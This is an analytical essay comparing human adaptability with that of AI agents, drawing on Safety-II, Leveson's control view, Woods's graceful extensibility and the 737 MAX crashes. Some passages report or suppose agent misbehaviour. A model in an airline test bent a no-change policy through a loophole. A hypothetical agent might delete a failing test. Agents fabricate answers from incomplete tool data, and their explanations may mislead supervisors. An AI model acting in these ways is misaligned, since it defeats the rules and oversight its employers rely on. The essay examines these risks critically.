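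They also note that artificial intelligence makes systems more variable and less predictable. They say Safety-II seems better suited to such systems but also adds to the uncertainty about what the systems will do. Their warning should apply to trust in AI agents as well as trust in people, because an employer who assumes that either will cope has an excuse for not analysing what could go wrong.

### The difficulty of applying Safety-II in hospitals

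Verhagen and colleagues are more sympathetic to Safety-II, but they argue that hospitals find it hard to use. With Hollnagel's method, an analyst can describe in detail how the work on a ward varies, but gets little guidance on what to change. In his book, Hollnagel recommends "dampening" variability that is getting out of control. The established ways of doing this are rules and barriers, so the hospital returns to Safety-I methods.

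The results of Safety-II are also hard to measure. It began partly as a criticism of judging safety by counting adverse events, so it would be odd to judge Safety-II by the same count. But a hospital that doesn't count them will struggle to tell whether its patients are safer. Verhagen and colleagues found few studies that had developed and tested a Safety-II intervention, and they suggest borrowing methods from education, where teachers may assess competence from a portfolio of work. Two years earlier, Cooper had written that no published, peer-reviewed evidence showed whether any of the approach's propositions were valid.

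Verhagen and colleagues look for indirect evidence for Safety-II in safety projects that have worked. One of these, the Michigan Keystone project, reduced bloodstream infections with a checklist, a supply cart and a change of culture, among other measures. They point out that teams had to adapt the checklist to their own wards, which fits Safety-II. But a checklist that prevents infections fits Safety-I at least as well, so the project doesn't help much in choosing between the two.

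Their best example is an experienced secretary who kept a personal checklist for managing patients' blood-thinning drugs around operations, although this was not formally part of the job. If a treatment plan looked unusual, the secretary could phone the doctors and ask whether they had intended it. A hospital that automated the job from its official description would lose this check, and no one could tell from the accident statistics that it had existed.

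The lack of trials is a serious objection to Safety-II as a programme for hospitals to adopt, but a much weaker one to the claim that people's adjustments keep patients safe. The secretary's phone calls could be preventing harm even if no one has found a way to encourage more of them. Verhagen and colleagues recommend a mixture of strict routines and freedom to adjust. A specialised clinic that repeats the same operation can rely on strict routines, while staff treating patients with several illnesses need more freedom. Since hospitals cannot study all their everyday work, they could start with work related to problems that incidents have already revealed.

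### Safety-III, and where Leveson and Hollnagel part

Leveson calls her alternative Safety-III, though she says engineers have used parts of it for 70 years. She argues that variability is harmless as long as behaviour stays within safe limits, and that people usually have good reasons for varying what they do. She therefore wants engineers to design the whole system so that ordinary variation is safe and exceeding the limits does not cause a loss.

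Hospital tubing illustrates the order in which she would try safety measures. Different tubes deliver drugs, oxygen and food, and universal connectors allow a nurse to attach the wrong one. The best solution is to make connectors that do not fit each other, which removes the hazard. If that costs too much, the hospital can adopt policies that make wrong connections rarer. The last resort is to notice a wrong connection and reverse it before the patient is seriously harmed. She thinks combining prevention with a way to reverse the hazard is usually safest.

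Engineers need a way to find hazards. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, says that most of their tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about accidents that are no longer complete. Her methods, STPA for analysing hazards in advance and CAST for investigating accidents, treat an accident as a problem of control. A controller acts on a process, receives feedback and acts again, and this loop can go wrong even if no component has failed. In the case of the missing drug, for example, the nurse and the electronic record both worked as people had always expected.

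On the insulin ward, the hazard is that a patient gets insulin but no food. The hospital could remove most of this hazard by sending the insulin up with the meal trays, so that nobody could inject a patient before the food arrived. Nurses could still vary the rest of their work, but they could no longer start injections early on short-staffed evenings.

Leveson and Hollnagel agree on more than her tone suggests. Both think people should be free to adjust their work and that systems need people to handle unexpected events. Leveson writes that this ability "is exactly why we do not automate them out" of systems. Some military aircraft are so unstable that only a computer can adjust their control surfaces fast enough, but she notes that even these have a pilot to manage the automation.

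Hollnagel and Leveson disagree about what makes the adjustments succeed. Hollnagel gives most of the credit to the people and wants managers to understand and support what they do. Leveson thinks people can adjust successfully only if the design allows it, so she would start by changing the design. Hollnagel also says that managers cannot prevent failures by constraining variability, which Leveson calls an overgeneralisation. Airlines lock cockpit doors, even though a locked door allowed a Germanwings co-pilot to keep his captain out and fly into a mountain. Leveson considers attacks from the cabin much more likely, so the lock is worth having. She is right that constraints can prevent failures, and the ward's rule against early injections may be another example.

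Provan, Woods and colleagues reply that organisations do not have to choose between control and adaptation. Under *centralised control*, experts decide in advance what is safe and managers press everyone to conform. Under *guided adaptability*, the organisation still plans, but it expects the plan to go out of date, looks for places where it no longer fits, and helps people change it safely. They say guided adaptability builds on centralised control, and they include Leveson's accident model among the tools it can use. Woods also argues that people need plans to notice surprises. For example, a nurse who expects the trays at six can tell by ten past that something is wrong.

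This reply removes much of the disagreement, but somebody still has to decide when to follow the plan and when to depart from it. Provan and colleagues leave this to managers, safety staff and frontline workers, and they describe their proposals as tentative. Leveson's hazard analysis could supply part of the missing guidance. For example, staff could be required to follow the plan wherever departing from it could cause harm that nobody could reverse in time, and be free to adapt elsewhere. The blog post *safe by design* (2020) reaches a similar compromise. It calls dependence on human adaptation both dangerous and inevitable, and recommends designing systems to reduce the danger while building people's expertise for what remains.

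### What anyone needs in order to recover

Hollnagel says that people can detect and correct a problem before it becomes serious. Leveson replies that they can do this only if the system's design lets them, and she takes three requirements from Rasmussen. She calls whoever or whatever steers the process the *controller*, which may be an operator, a manager, software or a social structure.

1. **The controller can tell that something is wrong.** It needs to know that the system has entered a hazardous state, or a state that comes before one. Otherwise it has no reason to respond.
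2. **The controller gets accurate information about the current state in time to use it.** A doctor has to learn that a patient is reacting badly to a drug while it is still possible to reverse the effects. A correct entry in the patient's record is no help if it arrives the next morning, or if nobody can find it.
3. **The controller can do something about it.** It needs a way to reverse the error or move the system to a safer state. The "undo" button in a word processor is a simple example. A doctor who knows that the standard drug is wrong for a patient must also be able to obtain the alternative.

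In 2011 a tsunami flooded the basement of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where electrical equipment that the operators needed was located. Without power, their instruments stopped working, and they could not take effective action to control the reactors. Leveson describes the operators as highly trained and potentially resilient, but the plant's design left them with little they could do.

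Flight 232 complicates Leveson's account a little. The DC-10's designers had provided no way to steer without hydraulics, but the crew discovered that they could steer with the throttles. The design had met the third requirement by accident. A controller may therefore be able to do more than its designers had in mind. Leveson accepts that it may sometimes be impossible to design for unforeseen events, and that resilience will always have limits. She advises giving the controller information about the current state and ways to change it, which may help even with an event that no one has imagined.

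She says that software, or any automated controller meant to respond to hazards, has the same need to detect a hazardous state. Provan and colleagues, by contrast, write that "people, and only people" can adapt to a complex and changing world. The three requirements cannot settle that disagreement, because a controller could meet all of them and still misunderstand the situation or choose the wrong remedy. But they imply that recovery depends on what the system lets its controller see and do, whether that controller is a person or a machine.

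Suppose the hospital puts an AI agent in charge of the insulin round. To prevent Thursday's collapse, the agent would need data showing that the trays were late, which patients had already received insulin, and where those patients were. It would also need a way to send somebody with juice. A nurse can learn some of this by walking down the corridor, while the agent has only the data the hospital gives it. With access to the kitchen and X-ray schedules, however, it might detect a conflict that no nurse on the ward could see.

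A fair comparison between the nurse and the agent has to account for this. If the agent fails because nobody connected it to the kitchen, the failure is poor evidence about its ability to adapt, and the hospital may be able to fix the problem without a better agent. But each new permission also gives the agent another way to cause harm, so it makes sense for the hospital to start with reversible actions.

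## The case that replacing people removes the ability to adapt

Leveson's requirements describe what a controller needs to recover from a problem. Woods starts from the fact that any controller, however well equipped, will eventually meet an event it cannot handle. He argues that the extra ability needed then usually comes from people, and he supports this by combining a general theory about anything that adapts with evidence about automation, mostly from aircraft.

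### Why every unit eventually runs out of responses

Woods's theory of graceful extensibility (2018) assumes that resources are always finite and that change continues. Woods derives ten propositions from these assumptions. He calls them "proto-theorems", and they still need testing. *Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues, 2021) restates all ten in Woods's three groups: managing the risk of saturation, networks of adaptive units, and outmaneuvering constraints.

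An adaptive unit is anything that adjusts its behaviour to conditions, such as a nurse, a ward, a railway company or a piece of software. Its finite resources limit its range of responses, and because conditions keep changing, some event will eventually fall outside that range. Woods calls the part of the range still available to a unit its *capacity for maneuver*, and the point at which none is left *saturation*. A unit is brittle if it cannot find more capacity as it nears saturation.

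The propositions about saturation imply that a unit has to notice its spare capacity is running low while it still has some left. Suppose the two nurses on the short-staffed insulin ward are coping well when a patient falls, and one of them has to stay with him for half an hour. The other can still finish the round, but she could not deal with a second fall. A good nurse would phone for help then, before anything has gone wrong with the round.

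The software blog Surfing Complexity gives a similar example from computer operations. Many services automatically add servers when traffic rises, an adaptation their designers planned. Sometimes the mix of requests changes so that more servers do not help, and the instructions don't cover the problem. The engineers on call then have to improvise, perhaps by redirecting traffic or changing a setting. The hardware and software have failed on their own, but the system that includes the engineers has changed itself to deal with something new, which is what Woods means by graceful extensibility. A company that dismissed the engineers would lose the part of the system that could do this.

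### Why no unit can manage alone

No unit can hold enough reserve for every surprise, so units depend on their neighbours. According to the propositions about networks, neighbours can watch each other and share the risk of saturation, but each also has its own goals and pressures. A neighbour's actions can therefore add to a unit's capacity or use it up. On flight 232, the instructor from first class gave the pilots another pair of hands, while on the insulin ward, the porter's delay used up the nurses' margin for error.

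This matters for replacement because a nurse does more than her own tasks. She can help another ward when it is struggling, or sit with a frightened patient while a colleague deals with an emergency. A device that only gives injections might give them better than she does, but it couldn't do any of this other work. An employer who compared the device with the nurse on injections alone would miss this loss.

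The propositions about constraints explain why organisations tend to make such mistakes. Units need a *base* capacity for ordinary conditions and an *extended* capacity for surprises, and improving one can reduce the other. A hospital that cuts its spare staff will look more efficient on most evenings. Each unit sees the world from one position, so it needs to compare its view with other units' views. Units also generally misjudge how much they can handle. Woods says organisations explain away the need for extra capacity by saying that surprises are rare, that the record is improving, or that the response would have been fine if people had kept to their roles.

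The two assumptions seem hard to deny, but they apply to people as much as to machines. A nurse also has finite resources, and some events will exceed her abilities. The theory therefore implies that something must supply extra capacity, but not that it must be a person. To argue that people are needed, Woods adds that engineers who optimise a system for the conditions they expect tend to make it more fragile in others, yet systems collapse less often than this would suggest. He thinks people prevent the rest of the expected collapses, mostly unnoticed. This is plausible, but testing it would require estimating how often systems would collapse without people, and generous engineering margins could also be preventing some collapses.

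Moerman and colleagues tested the theory on the Fyra V250, a high-speed train that Dutch and Belgian railways introduced between Amsterdam and Brussels on 9 December 2012. They withdrew it on 17 January 2013, after ice tore a base plate off one train and others kept having problems. The operators had little experience of designing or building high-speed trains, so their contract left both to the supplier. They hoped to pass on the risk, but the contract also made it harder for them to monitor the work and spot maintenance problems early. The existing Benelux service had ended, so they had no good alternative when the new trains failed.

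The researchers coded 176 relevant items from reports, memos and videos, and concluded that most of the patterns in the theory matched the case. This is a weak test, since they chose the case because it had failed, and propositions this general would probably fit many failed projects. They also counted one pattern as observed while noting that it reflected traditional risk management, not saturation in Woods's sense. Comparing the Fyra with a train that entered service smoothly would test the theory better. Still, the old Benelux trains are a good example of a reserve that may have looked redundant until the replacement broke down.

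### Three ways that adaptive systems fail

In 2011 Woods and Matthieu Branlat described three basic patterns of failure in adaptive systems. All three occur in organisations staffed by people, including fire brigades.

*Decompensation* means running out of capacity because trouble grows faster than the response. Suppose a team of engineers can clear ten faults an hour. A network problem raises new faults to fourteen an hour, so the backlog grows by four an hour. The company starts losing orders once the backlog passes fifteen. Extra engineers would double the team's speed, but they need two hours to arrive. If the team calls them after one hour, with four faults waiting, they arrive when the backlog is twelve and start to reduce it. If the team waits until the backlog reaches twelve, they arrive when it is twenty, and the company has been losing orders for over an hour.

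A fire commander who waits until the need for more crews is certain has usually waited too long, but calling for them earlier can look premature. Commanders therefore try to keep some crews in reserve.

Units can also work *at cross-purposes*, each doing something sensible that makes matters worse for the others. For example, one group of firefighters may aim its hoses in a way that endangers a second group on the other side of the building or blocks the second group's escape route. The accident on the insulin ward was another example.

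The remaining pattern is *getting stuck in outdated behaviour*, in which people keep using a strategy after the conditions it worked in have changed. If the hospital moved its kitchen to another site and the trays began to arrive at half past six, the nurses' habit of starting injections at ten to six would become dangerous. They might continue for some days, especially if the first few late deliveries looked like one-off delays.

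These patterns are useful as a list of what to check before replacing somebody, but they do not show that a person is better than a machine, since people fail in these ways too. In the ward example, a manager could ask who would call for help early, who would notice that the wards' plans conflict, and who would realise that the kitchen's new schedule makes the old routine unsafe.

### Machines that act correctly for the wrong world

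Woods makes a more direct argument about automation in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024), written with Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher. The paper begins with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about *literal-minded* machines. A literal-minded machine cannot detect whether its model matches the world it is in, so it can take actions that are correct according to the model but cause harm.

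The paper's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down if it pitched up too far. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the nose's angle. When that sensor failed, the aircraft was flying at a normal angle, but MCAS's model showed the nose much too high. MCAS therefore pushed the nose down, as its designers had intended for an aircraft in that position. The "wrong" in the paper's title refers to this kind of error, which can occur without any malfunction in the software.

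MCAS was also "strong", meaning that it had the authority to act. A wrong model does little harm in a machine that can only display a warning. MCAS could move the horizontal tail faster than the pilots could counter it with the switches on their control columns. It ran for about ten seconds, paused for five, and repeated this for as long as the sensor's reading stayed high.

"Silent" means that the people nearby cannot easily see what the automation is doing. Dekker and Woods borrow a test from Earl Wiener, who studied pilots and automation in the 1980s. He asked whether the crew can readily answer "What's it doing now?" and "What is it going to do next?" Before the first crash, pilots did not know MCAS existed, because the manuals and training did not mention it by name. Boeing had also delivered about 80 per cent of the fleet with a non-working alert for disagreeing sensors.

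Finally, the crew could not easily redirect it. By the second crash, pilots had a procedure for switching off the electric system that moved the tail and turning a wheel by hand instead. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. The crew had to switch the electric system back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Dekker and Woods conclude that this combination is a risk wherever people give machines authority in a changing world. They want designers to treat it as one of the main ways a system can fail, from the first risk analysis onwards. They do not oppose automation as such, and they say engineers already know how to build machines that people can supervise properly.

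The two 737 MAX crashes show that a company can take away much of a crew's adaptive capacity while leaving the crew in place. They don't quite fit the claim that replacing people removes the ability to adapt, since both aircraft had two pilots. In Leveson's terms, the pilots on the first flight lacked accurate information about the cause, and those on the second also lacked an effective way to act. Their training and intelligence could not make up for this.

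Many engineers would blame bad design, because a second sensor and a check for disagreement would have prevented both crashes. Somebody at Boeing had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, and the company's test pilots had dismissed the concern. Dekker and Woods expect this objection and reply that people treat each such accident as a separate mistake with its own repair, and then the next machine fails because its model of the world is wrong in a different way. They are probably right that such errors will keep appearing. But they say only that these accidents happen regularly, without estimating how often, or how many accidents the same kind of automation prevents.

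Automation may prevent many accidents. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) credits several decades of automation with reducing the risk of losing control, colliding in mid-air and flying into the ground. It also lists new risks, including modes that pilots find hard to follow and pilots relying too much on automation. An airline that removed all its automation to avoid another failure like MCAS would almost certainly make flying more dangerous.

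Mumaw (2024) offers a different diagnosis in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*. He thinks human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface shows the crew what the automation is doing, including when it works as designed and still causes trouble. This covers much of what Dekker and Woods mean by "silent". The remedy it suggests, a better display, costs less than dividing the work differently, but it works only if somebody looks at the display. An employer who automates the whole job has to find another way to catch the mismatch.

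### Eighteen incidents and accidents in aviation

Rayo and colleagues (2025) looked for such mismatches in a larger set of cases in *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations*, a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Woods (2025) summarises the results in a December talk, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*. The method, "automation centered process tracing", follows the behaviour of the automated systems, whereas an ordinary investigation tends to follow the crew's decisions. It traces how the crew's understanding, the machines' activity and the real situation stopped matching, and how they came to match again if they did.

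According to some of the findings, automated systems sometimes counteracted or overruled the crew's attempts to fix a worsening situation, as MCAS did. They could also hide each other's misbehaviour. Suppose ice builds up on one wing and the autopilot keeps the aircraft level by correcting a little more each minute. The crew sees a level aircraft until the autopilot reaches its limit and switches off, and then has to take over an aircraft that is already rolling. Woods's slides call such handovers "bumpy, large, and late". This is also a case of decompensation, because the autopilot uses up its capacity without anyone noticing.

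Other findings show that the devices engineers add to make automation safer can create problems of their own. A system meant to detect a failure can miss it and delay the crew's diagnosis, or raise a false alarm and lead them to do the wrong thing. Connections between systems can spread a fault that would otherwise have stayed in one place, or defeat a backup. For example, two computers give little protection against a bad sensor if both depend on it. Pilots then had to work out the cause from ambiguous cues or too many alerts, sometimes at a busy stage of the flight, and the malfunction itself could leave them less time.

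According to the study, the crew played a central part in resolving these problems, mainly by *reconfiguring* the automation. This means changing which systems are on, what each one controls and what its goal is. This is difficult because a system may change its own mode with no obvious sign, and the crew may not know which system has authority over what. If an airline removed the pilots, somebody or something else would still have to reconfigure the systems when they interfered with each other.

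The study is better evidence than one pair of crashes, but it draws its cases from incidents and accidents, so it cannot show how often automation interferes with crews or corrects their errors on ordinary flights. The title mentions help as well as hindrance, yet all six main findings in Woods's summary are about hindrance. Woods also does not say how the researchers chose the eighteen cases or how many cases support each finding. The findings are therefore most useful as a list of things that can go wrong between crews and automation.

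### Woods's demand that agents work jointly with people

In the same talk, Woods extends the argument to AI agents. He expects them to misbehave as people give them more authority, and he expects more capable agents to do more damage before anyone stops them. He says the industry is "racing toward safety and systems engineering malpractice".

Woods is concerned partly because computer systems now depend on each other in ways that few people can follow. On 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, interrupted services at many seemingly unrelated organisations. Outages at Microsoft's Azure and at Cloudflare followed within about a month. Woods uses these outages to show how a single breakdown can spread, and why recovery requires many people and machines to coordinate. He does not attribute them to AI agents.

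He therefore wants designers to build agents for *joint activity*, work in which several people and machines depend on what the others are doing. An agent would have to coordinate with the others when something interrupts the work, and help resume it afterwards. If the hospital gave the insulin round to such an agent, the agent might post a notice at twenty to six that it would start the injections in ten minutes, provided the trays had left the kitchen. The X-ray staff could see this before sending for a patient.

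Woods describes several practical steps. One is a "What's Next" diagram, which shows people what each software agent is about to do so they can intervene before it acts. He admits that these diagrams exist only as custom-made examples and that nobody has tools for producing them on a large scale. Another step is to have agents track how close they are to saturation and adapt before they reach it.

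He also wants developers to test agents and people together. *Research Projects*, from the Cognitive Systems Engineering Lab at Ohio State University, where Woods works, describes one such method, called *joint activity testing*. Researchers make the problem steadily harder and measure how well the people and the machine perform together. They use the shape of the decline to try to predict performance in situations they did not test. In one study that Woods reports, AI assistance both helped and harmed people's performance, depending on the difficulty. Explanations from the AI did not improve the joint performance, which suggests that an agent's account of its reasoning may not be enough to make it easy to supervise.

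The FAA disagrees with part of this, and its framework advises designers to avoid the word "teaming" because automation is "a tool, not a person" and the word may mislead pilots about what it can do. Part of the disagreement is about vocabulary, since the FAA also wants pilots to have the information and controls they need in unforeseen conditions. But unlike a tool, an agent that makes its own plans has to tell its user when those plans change. Woods's approach therefore seems better suited to agents, provided that people do not take "joint" to mean that the agent will notice everything a colleague would.

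The framework calls a task *autonomous* if the automation performs it without supervision and the pilot has no means of performing it. Because nobody can intervene, such automation must reliably behave appropriately in "all possible operational conditions". If Woods is right that some event will always exceed a unit's range, no machine can meet this standard. A regulator could still decide that the remaining risk is small enough to accept, as it does for other parts of an aircraft.

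### How much of the case applies to agents that can re-plan

Nearly all of this evidence comes from machines that follow rules. MCAS had one response to a high reading, and it repeated that response until the aircraft crashed. An AI agent can drop a plan that isn't working and try another, so the assumption that a machine has a fixed set of responses does not apply to it. In 2021 Surfing Complexity assumed that nobody could write software that adapts to a new kind of failure, and added that companies would not need engineers on call if somebody could. Some companies are now testing whether AI agents can adapt in this way.

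In the abstract of his lecture *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods says he has been pointing out the brittleness of autonomous systems since 1987, and that people have played it down by expecting the next advance in AI to solve it. That record is a good reason to be cautious about new claims, but it covers earlier machines. An agent can also be somewhat brittle and still be worth using, as long as it copes with surprises about as well as the person it replaces, or well enough that its other advantages make up the difference.

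The theory's two assumptions also apply to AI agents. An agent has limited time, computing power, information and permissions, and some event will eventually exceed what it can do. The same is true of a nurse. We can't tell from the theory which of them can handle a wider range of events, or which fails more badly just outside its range. Answering those questions takes experiments, such as a study at the Ohio State lab that compares the graceful extensibility of all-human teams with that of teams of people and machines.

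Wiener's warning partly applies to AI agents. MCAS couldn't check its sensor's readings, whereas an agent can look for a second source or ask somebody, if it has access to one and actually does so. But it still depends on data from people and other machines. Suppose the kitchen's computer records a meal as delivered when the trolley leaves the kitchen. An agent that relied on this record would give the insulin before the meal reached the patient. It could make this same kind of mistake as MCAS even with far more knowledge of diabetes than MCAS had of flying.

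The point about authority applies fully, because the employer decides how much an agent may do. But a supervisor has more time to intervene in many office and software jobs than in a cockpit.

"Silent" fits agents less well, since they can report in plain language what they are doing and why. But an agent might report too much, and a supervisor with forty pages of explanation may be no better off than a pilot with forty alerts. The explanation could also be wrong. An agent that has misunderstood the situation will probably still explain itself clearly, and a supervisor with no other source of information may believe it.

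The propositions about networks may be the most useful ones for an employer. Suppose a company has six engineers who take turns on call and replaces four of them with agents. It may gain capacity in some ways, since it can start twenty copies of an agent within minutes, while extra engineers might need two hours to arrive. That would help a great deal with decompensation if the faults were numerous but familiar. But copies of one model have much the same knowledge and tendencies. If one misdiagnoses an unfamiliar fault, the others may well make the same mistake, and twenty copies could spread the wrong repair faster than one.

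The two remaining engineers would see the problem differently from the agents, but the agents could overload them by all asking for help at once, as Waymo's driverless cars did to Waymo's remote staff during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. Replacing the last two engineers would save comparatively little money and remove the only people who might see what all the agents had missed. Before replacing them, the company would need to know how often its agents get stuck on the same fault at the same time. It could find out by having several copies of the agent and the engineers work through old incidents separately.

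## The case that AI agents bring an adaptive ability of their own

On New Year's Eve 2025, an AI model run by Anthropic began returning server errors. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk from March 2026, Alex Palcuie, one of the engineers who keep the company's services running, describes asking an AI agent to investigate. The agent wrote a database query and traced the errors to image-processing code that had been in use for weeks. It then opened some of the failing requests and found exactly 22 images in each. Another query showed that about 200 accounts were sending such requests, all starting that night. A third found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way, most of which had never sent anything. The agent told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors because this was fraud.

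Palcuie says he would have filed a bug report for another team and not called in the account abuse staff on New Year's Eve. Nobody had written a rule connecting image errors with fraud. The agent got from the errors to the fraud by reading each result and deciding what to look at next, which MCAS could not do with its sensor.

This is one success, told by an employee of the company that makes the model. Palcuie had also written the agent a guide to how requests travel through the system, and the agent only diagnosed the problem. He does not think agents can replace the engineers on call yet. But the story shows why people think agents differ in kind from the automation that Woods and Hollnagel studied. An agent builds its responses from general-purpose commands rather than choosing from a list that its designers wrote. Ten commands can make 10,000 sequences of four, and most commands also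 accept free text. Nearly all of these sequences would be useless, so the agent relies on the broad knowledge of its language model (an AI model that has learned from a vast amount of text) to find a good one.

An agent's range still has an edge, as Woods's theory says it must. The claim is that the edge is much further out.

### How an agent revises its plan

When an action fails, the model usually receives an error message. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts errors by what the agent should do about them. If a server is briefly overloaded, the agent should repeat the request. If the message names a missing value, the agent should supply it and try again. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. Other errors are ambiguous. A missing file might mean that somebody moved it, that the agent has the wrong name, or that an earlier step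 never ran, so the agent has to investigate before choosing a response.

Even repeating a request takes some judgement. If a payment request gets no answer, the payment may still have gone through, and an agent that tries again could pay twice.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds failures that look like successes, such as a stock system that reports a negative number of items. The agent gets no error message, so it has to notice for itself that the answer makes no sense. The mechanism is weak here. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) found that agents often accept incomplete data and build an answer on it.

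If a whole plan fails, the agent has to decide how much of it to keep. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) instructs the model to judge whether it can save the old plan, and then either start again or continue from the last action that worked. Starting again wastes finished work, but continuing may preserve the mistake that caused the failure.

Some of an agent's recovery comes from the software around the model. According to Woo and colleagues, one of Google's toolkits for building agents includes a component that retries a failed tool up to three times and adds advice for the model. The retries are a designed response, like an autopilot's, and shouldn't count as evidence that the agent can adapt. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system that combines built-in retries and regular checkpoints with the model's own ability to adapt. Its engineers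 found that telling an agent a tool was failing and "letting it adapt works surprisingly well".

Some developers now give the model more freedom. iLert, a German company, sells an agent that investigates failures in computer services. In SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE*, iLert's chief executive, who has a commercial interest in the agent, says the team began with over a thousand lines of instructions describing the usual path to a diagnosis. He says they now mostly give the agent a goal and let it work out the steps, partly because written procedures fall short when an incident is new. The original instructions were work-as-imagined, and Yildiz ran into the same gap between them and actual work that Hollnagel describes in hospitals.

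### Releasing a repair while a supplier is down

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges its customers twice. An engineer has written a fix and asks an agent to release it. To build the new version, the shop's systems have to download a software library from a public website, which is down.

| What happens | Where the response came from |
|---|---|
| The download fails, and the build system tries three more times. | Designed: an engineer set the number of retries. |
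| The agent reads the error and checks the website's status page, which reports an outage with no end time. | Composed by the agent. |
| Waiting would mean more double charges, so the agent searches the shop's own servers. It finds a copy of the library left over from last night's build. | Composed. |
| The agent calculates the copy's checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It matches the code on record. | Composed, but engineers had designed the record. |
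| The agent writes a short script that makes this one build use the stored copy. | Composed: the script is a new tool. |
| The build works, but one test fails because it also contacts the public website. The release system blocks the new version. | Designed: no version with a failed test goes out without approval. |
| The agent explains the failed test to the engineer on call and asks whether to go ahead. | The approval rule is designed, and the agent composed the explanation. |
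| The engineer agrees. The system sends the new version to one customer in a hundred, and then to everyone. | Designed. |
| The agent checks that the double charges have stopped, deletes its script and leaves a note about the outage. | Composed. |

"Composed" here means that nobody at the shop or the AI company wrote a rule for the situation. Engineers have long used stored copies this way, and the model probably learned the idea from their writing. But the engineer with the barcode scanner also combined things he already knew, so drawing on a known idea hardly disqualifies the agent.

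The steps the agent composed relied heavily on steps people had designed. The agent could search the servers because somebody had given it access, and trust the copy because somebody had kept a record of checksums. In Leveson's terms, the shop had given its controller, the agent, good information and a way to act. Without access to the servers, the agent could only have waited or asked for help.

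The agent could also have used its freedom badly, by deleting the failed test or downloading the library from a stranger's website. Something somewhat similar happened when Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.5 as an airline's customer service agent. The airline's policy did not allow changes to the cheapest tickets, but the model worked out that a customer could upgrade to a better cabin, which the policy did allow, and then change the flight. A customer would call this resourceful, but the airline had written the policy to prevent that outcome. Human staff bend rules for customers too, and an employer who wants adaptable agents will have to decide which rules they may bend, as it does for staff.

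An agent can sometimes make work easier for later agents, which is close to what Hollnagel means by learning. Anthropic gave an agent a tool with a faulty description. The agent tried the tool dozens of times, then rewrote the description to help others avoid the errors it had met. Later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40 per cent less time.

### Random scatter and adjustment to conditions

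An AI agent's "performance variability" includes both adjustment to different conditions and random scatter when nothing has changed, and the two need to be separated.

Runs of the same agent vary because a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually by drawing at random from the likely candidates. Engineers can set the model to always take the most likely token, but tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic can still make its output vary. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of agents on 500 programming tasks. Runs of the same agent on the same task typically diverged within the first 1 per cent of the text.

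In one pair of runs on the same task, with the randomness turned off, the model wrote the same 93 tokens before the runs diverged. One run then planned to search for a particular piece of code, searched a single file, and later put its repair in the wrong place. The other planned to check the source code more generally, searched a whole folder, and fixed the problem.

An employer can tell scatter from adjustment by repeating the job under different conditions. Suppose the shop has its agent release the repair ten times with the public website working and ten times with it down. If the agent uses the stored copy in about half the runs either way, the variation is scatter. If it never uses the copy when the website works but uses it nine times out of ten when the website is down, the variation is adjustment with a little scatter.

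Safety-II values variation in how people work only when it is an adjustment to conditions. The nurses on the insulin ward started early because one of them was off sick, and this got the round done. Starting early on random evenings would have gained them nothing and made them harder for their colleagues to predict. An agent's varied behaviour is therefore not evidence that it can adapt.

Variation between attempts can still be useful if the agent gets several tries. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, a model called DeepSWE-preview with one set of tools solved 34.4 per cent of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 per cent all five times. An employer who can identify the successful attempt therefore gets a success rate close to 52.9 per cent, while one who needs the agent to succeed every time gets 15.5 per cent. The tasks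 were ordinary software repairs, and stronger models showed smaller gaps, so the figures illustrate the effect but do not measure how today's agents cope with surprises.

The employer benefits only if it can recognise a good attempt and the bad ones are harmless. The shop could meet both conditions by letting five copies of the agent build the new version on isolated machines and keeping one that passes the tests. A hospital cannot try five insulin doses on a patient to find the best one, because a wrong dose can cause harm. Repairing a live service falls somewhere in between. A failed attempt may change the system that the next attempt has to repair, and the service may recover for an unrelated reason, so an attempt may be credited with a recovery it didn't cause.

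Retrying also does little for an agent that fails in the same way every time. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expenses task in one run and 0.10 in another, so retrying was worthwhile. Another model scored 0.10 in all three runs.

### Speed, availability and stamina

Agents read faster than people. Palcuie considers his agent "superhuman" at gathering information, since it can query many systems at once and doesn't get bored after thousands of lines of records. Anthropic reports that letting agents search in parallel cut the time for complex research by up to 90 per cent. Speed matters most when a problem is growing, as in Woods's pattern of decompensation. But Google's reliability engineers warn that an agent's mistake can spread further and faster than a person's. Speed is therefore safest for gathering information or for actions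 that somebody can undo.

An agent is also available at three in the morning. Yildiz allows an engineer about two minutes to answer the call and two more to reach a laptop, and he wants his agent's diagnosis to be ready by then. However, the agent needs a network, a data centre and usually an AI company's servers, and any of these may be part of the outage. Palcuie's job includes fixing Claude when it goes down, which has to be done without Claude. A company that relies on agents in emergencies needs a second supplier or some people who can do the work without agents.

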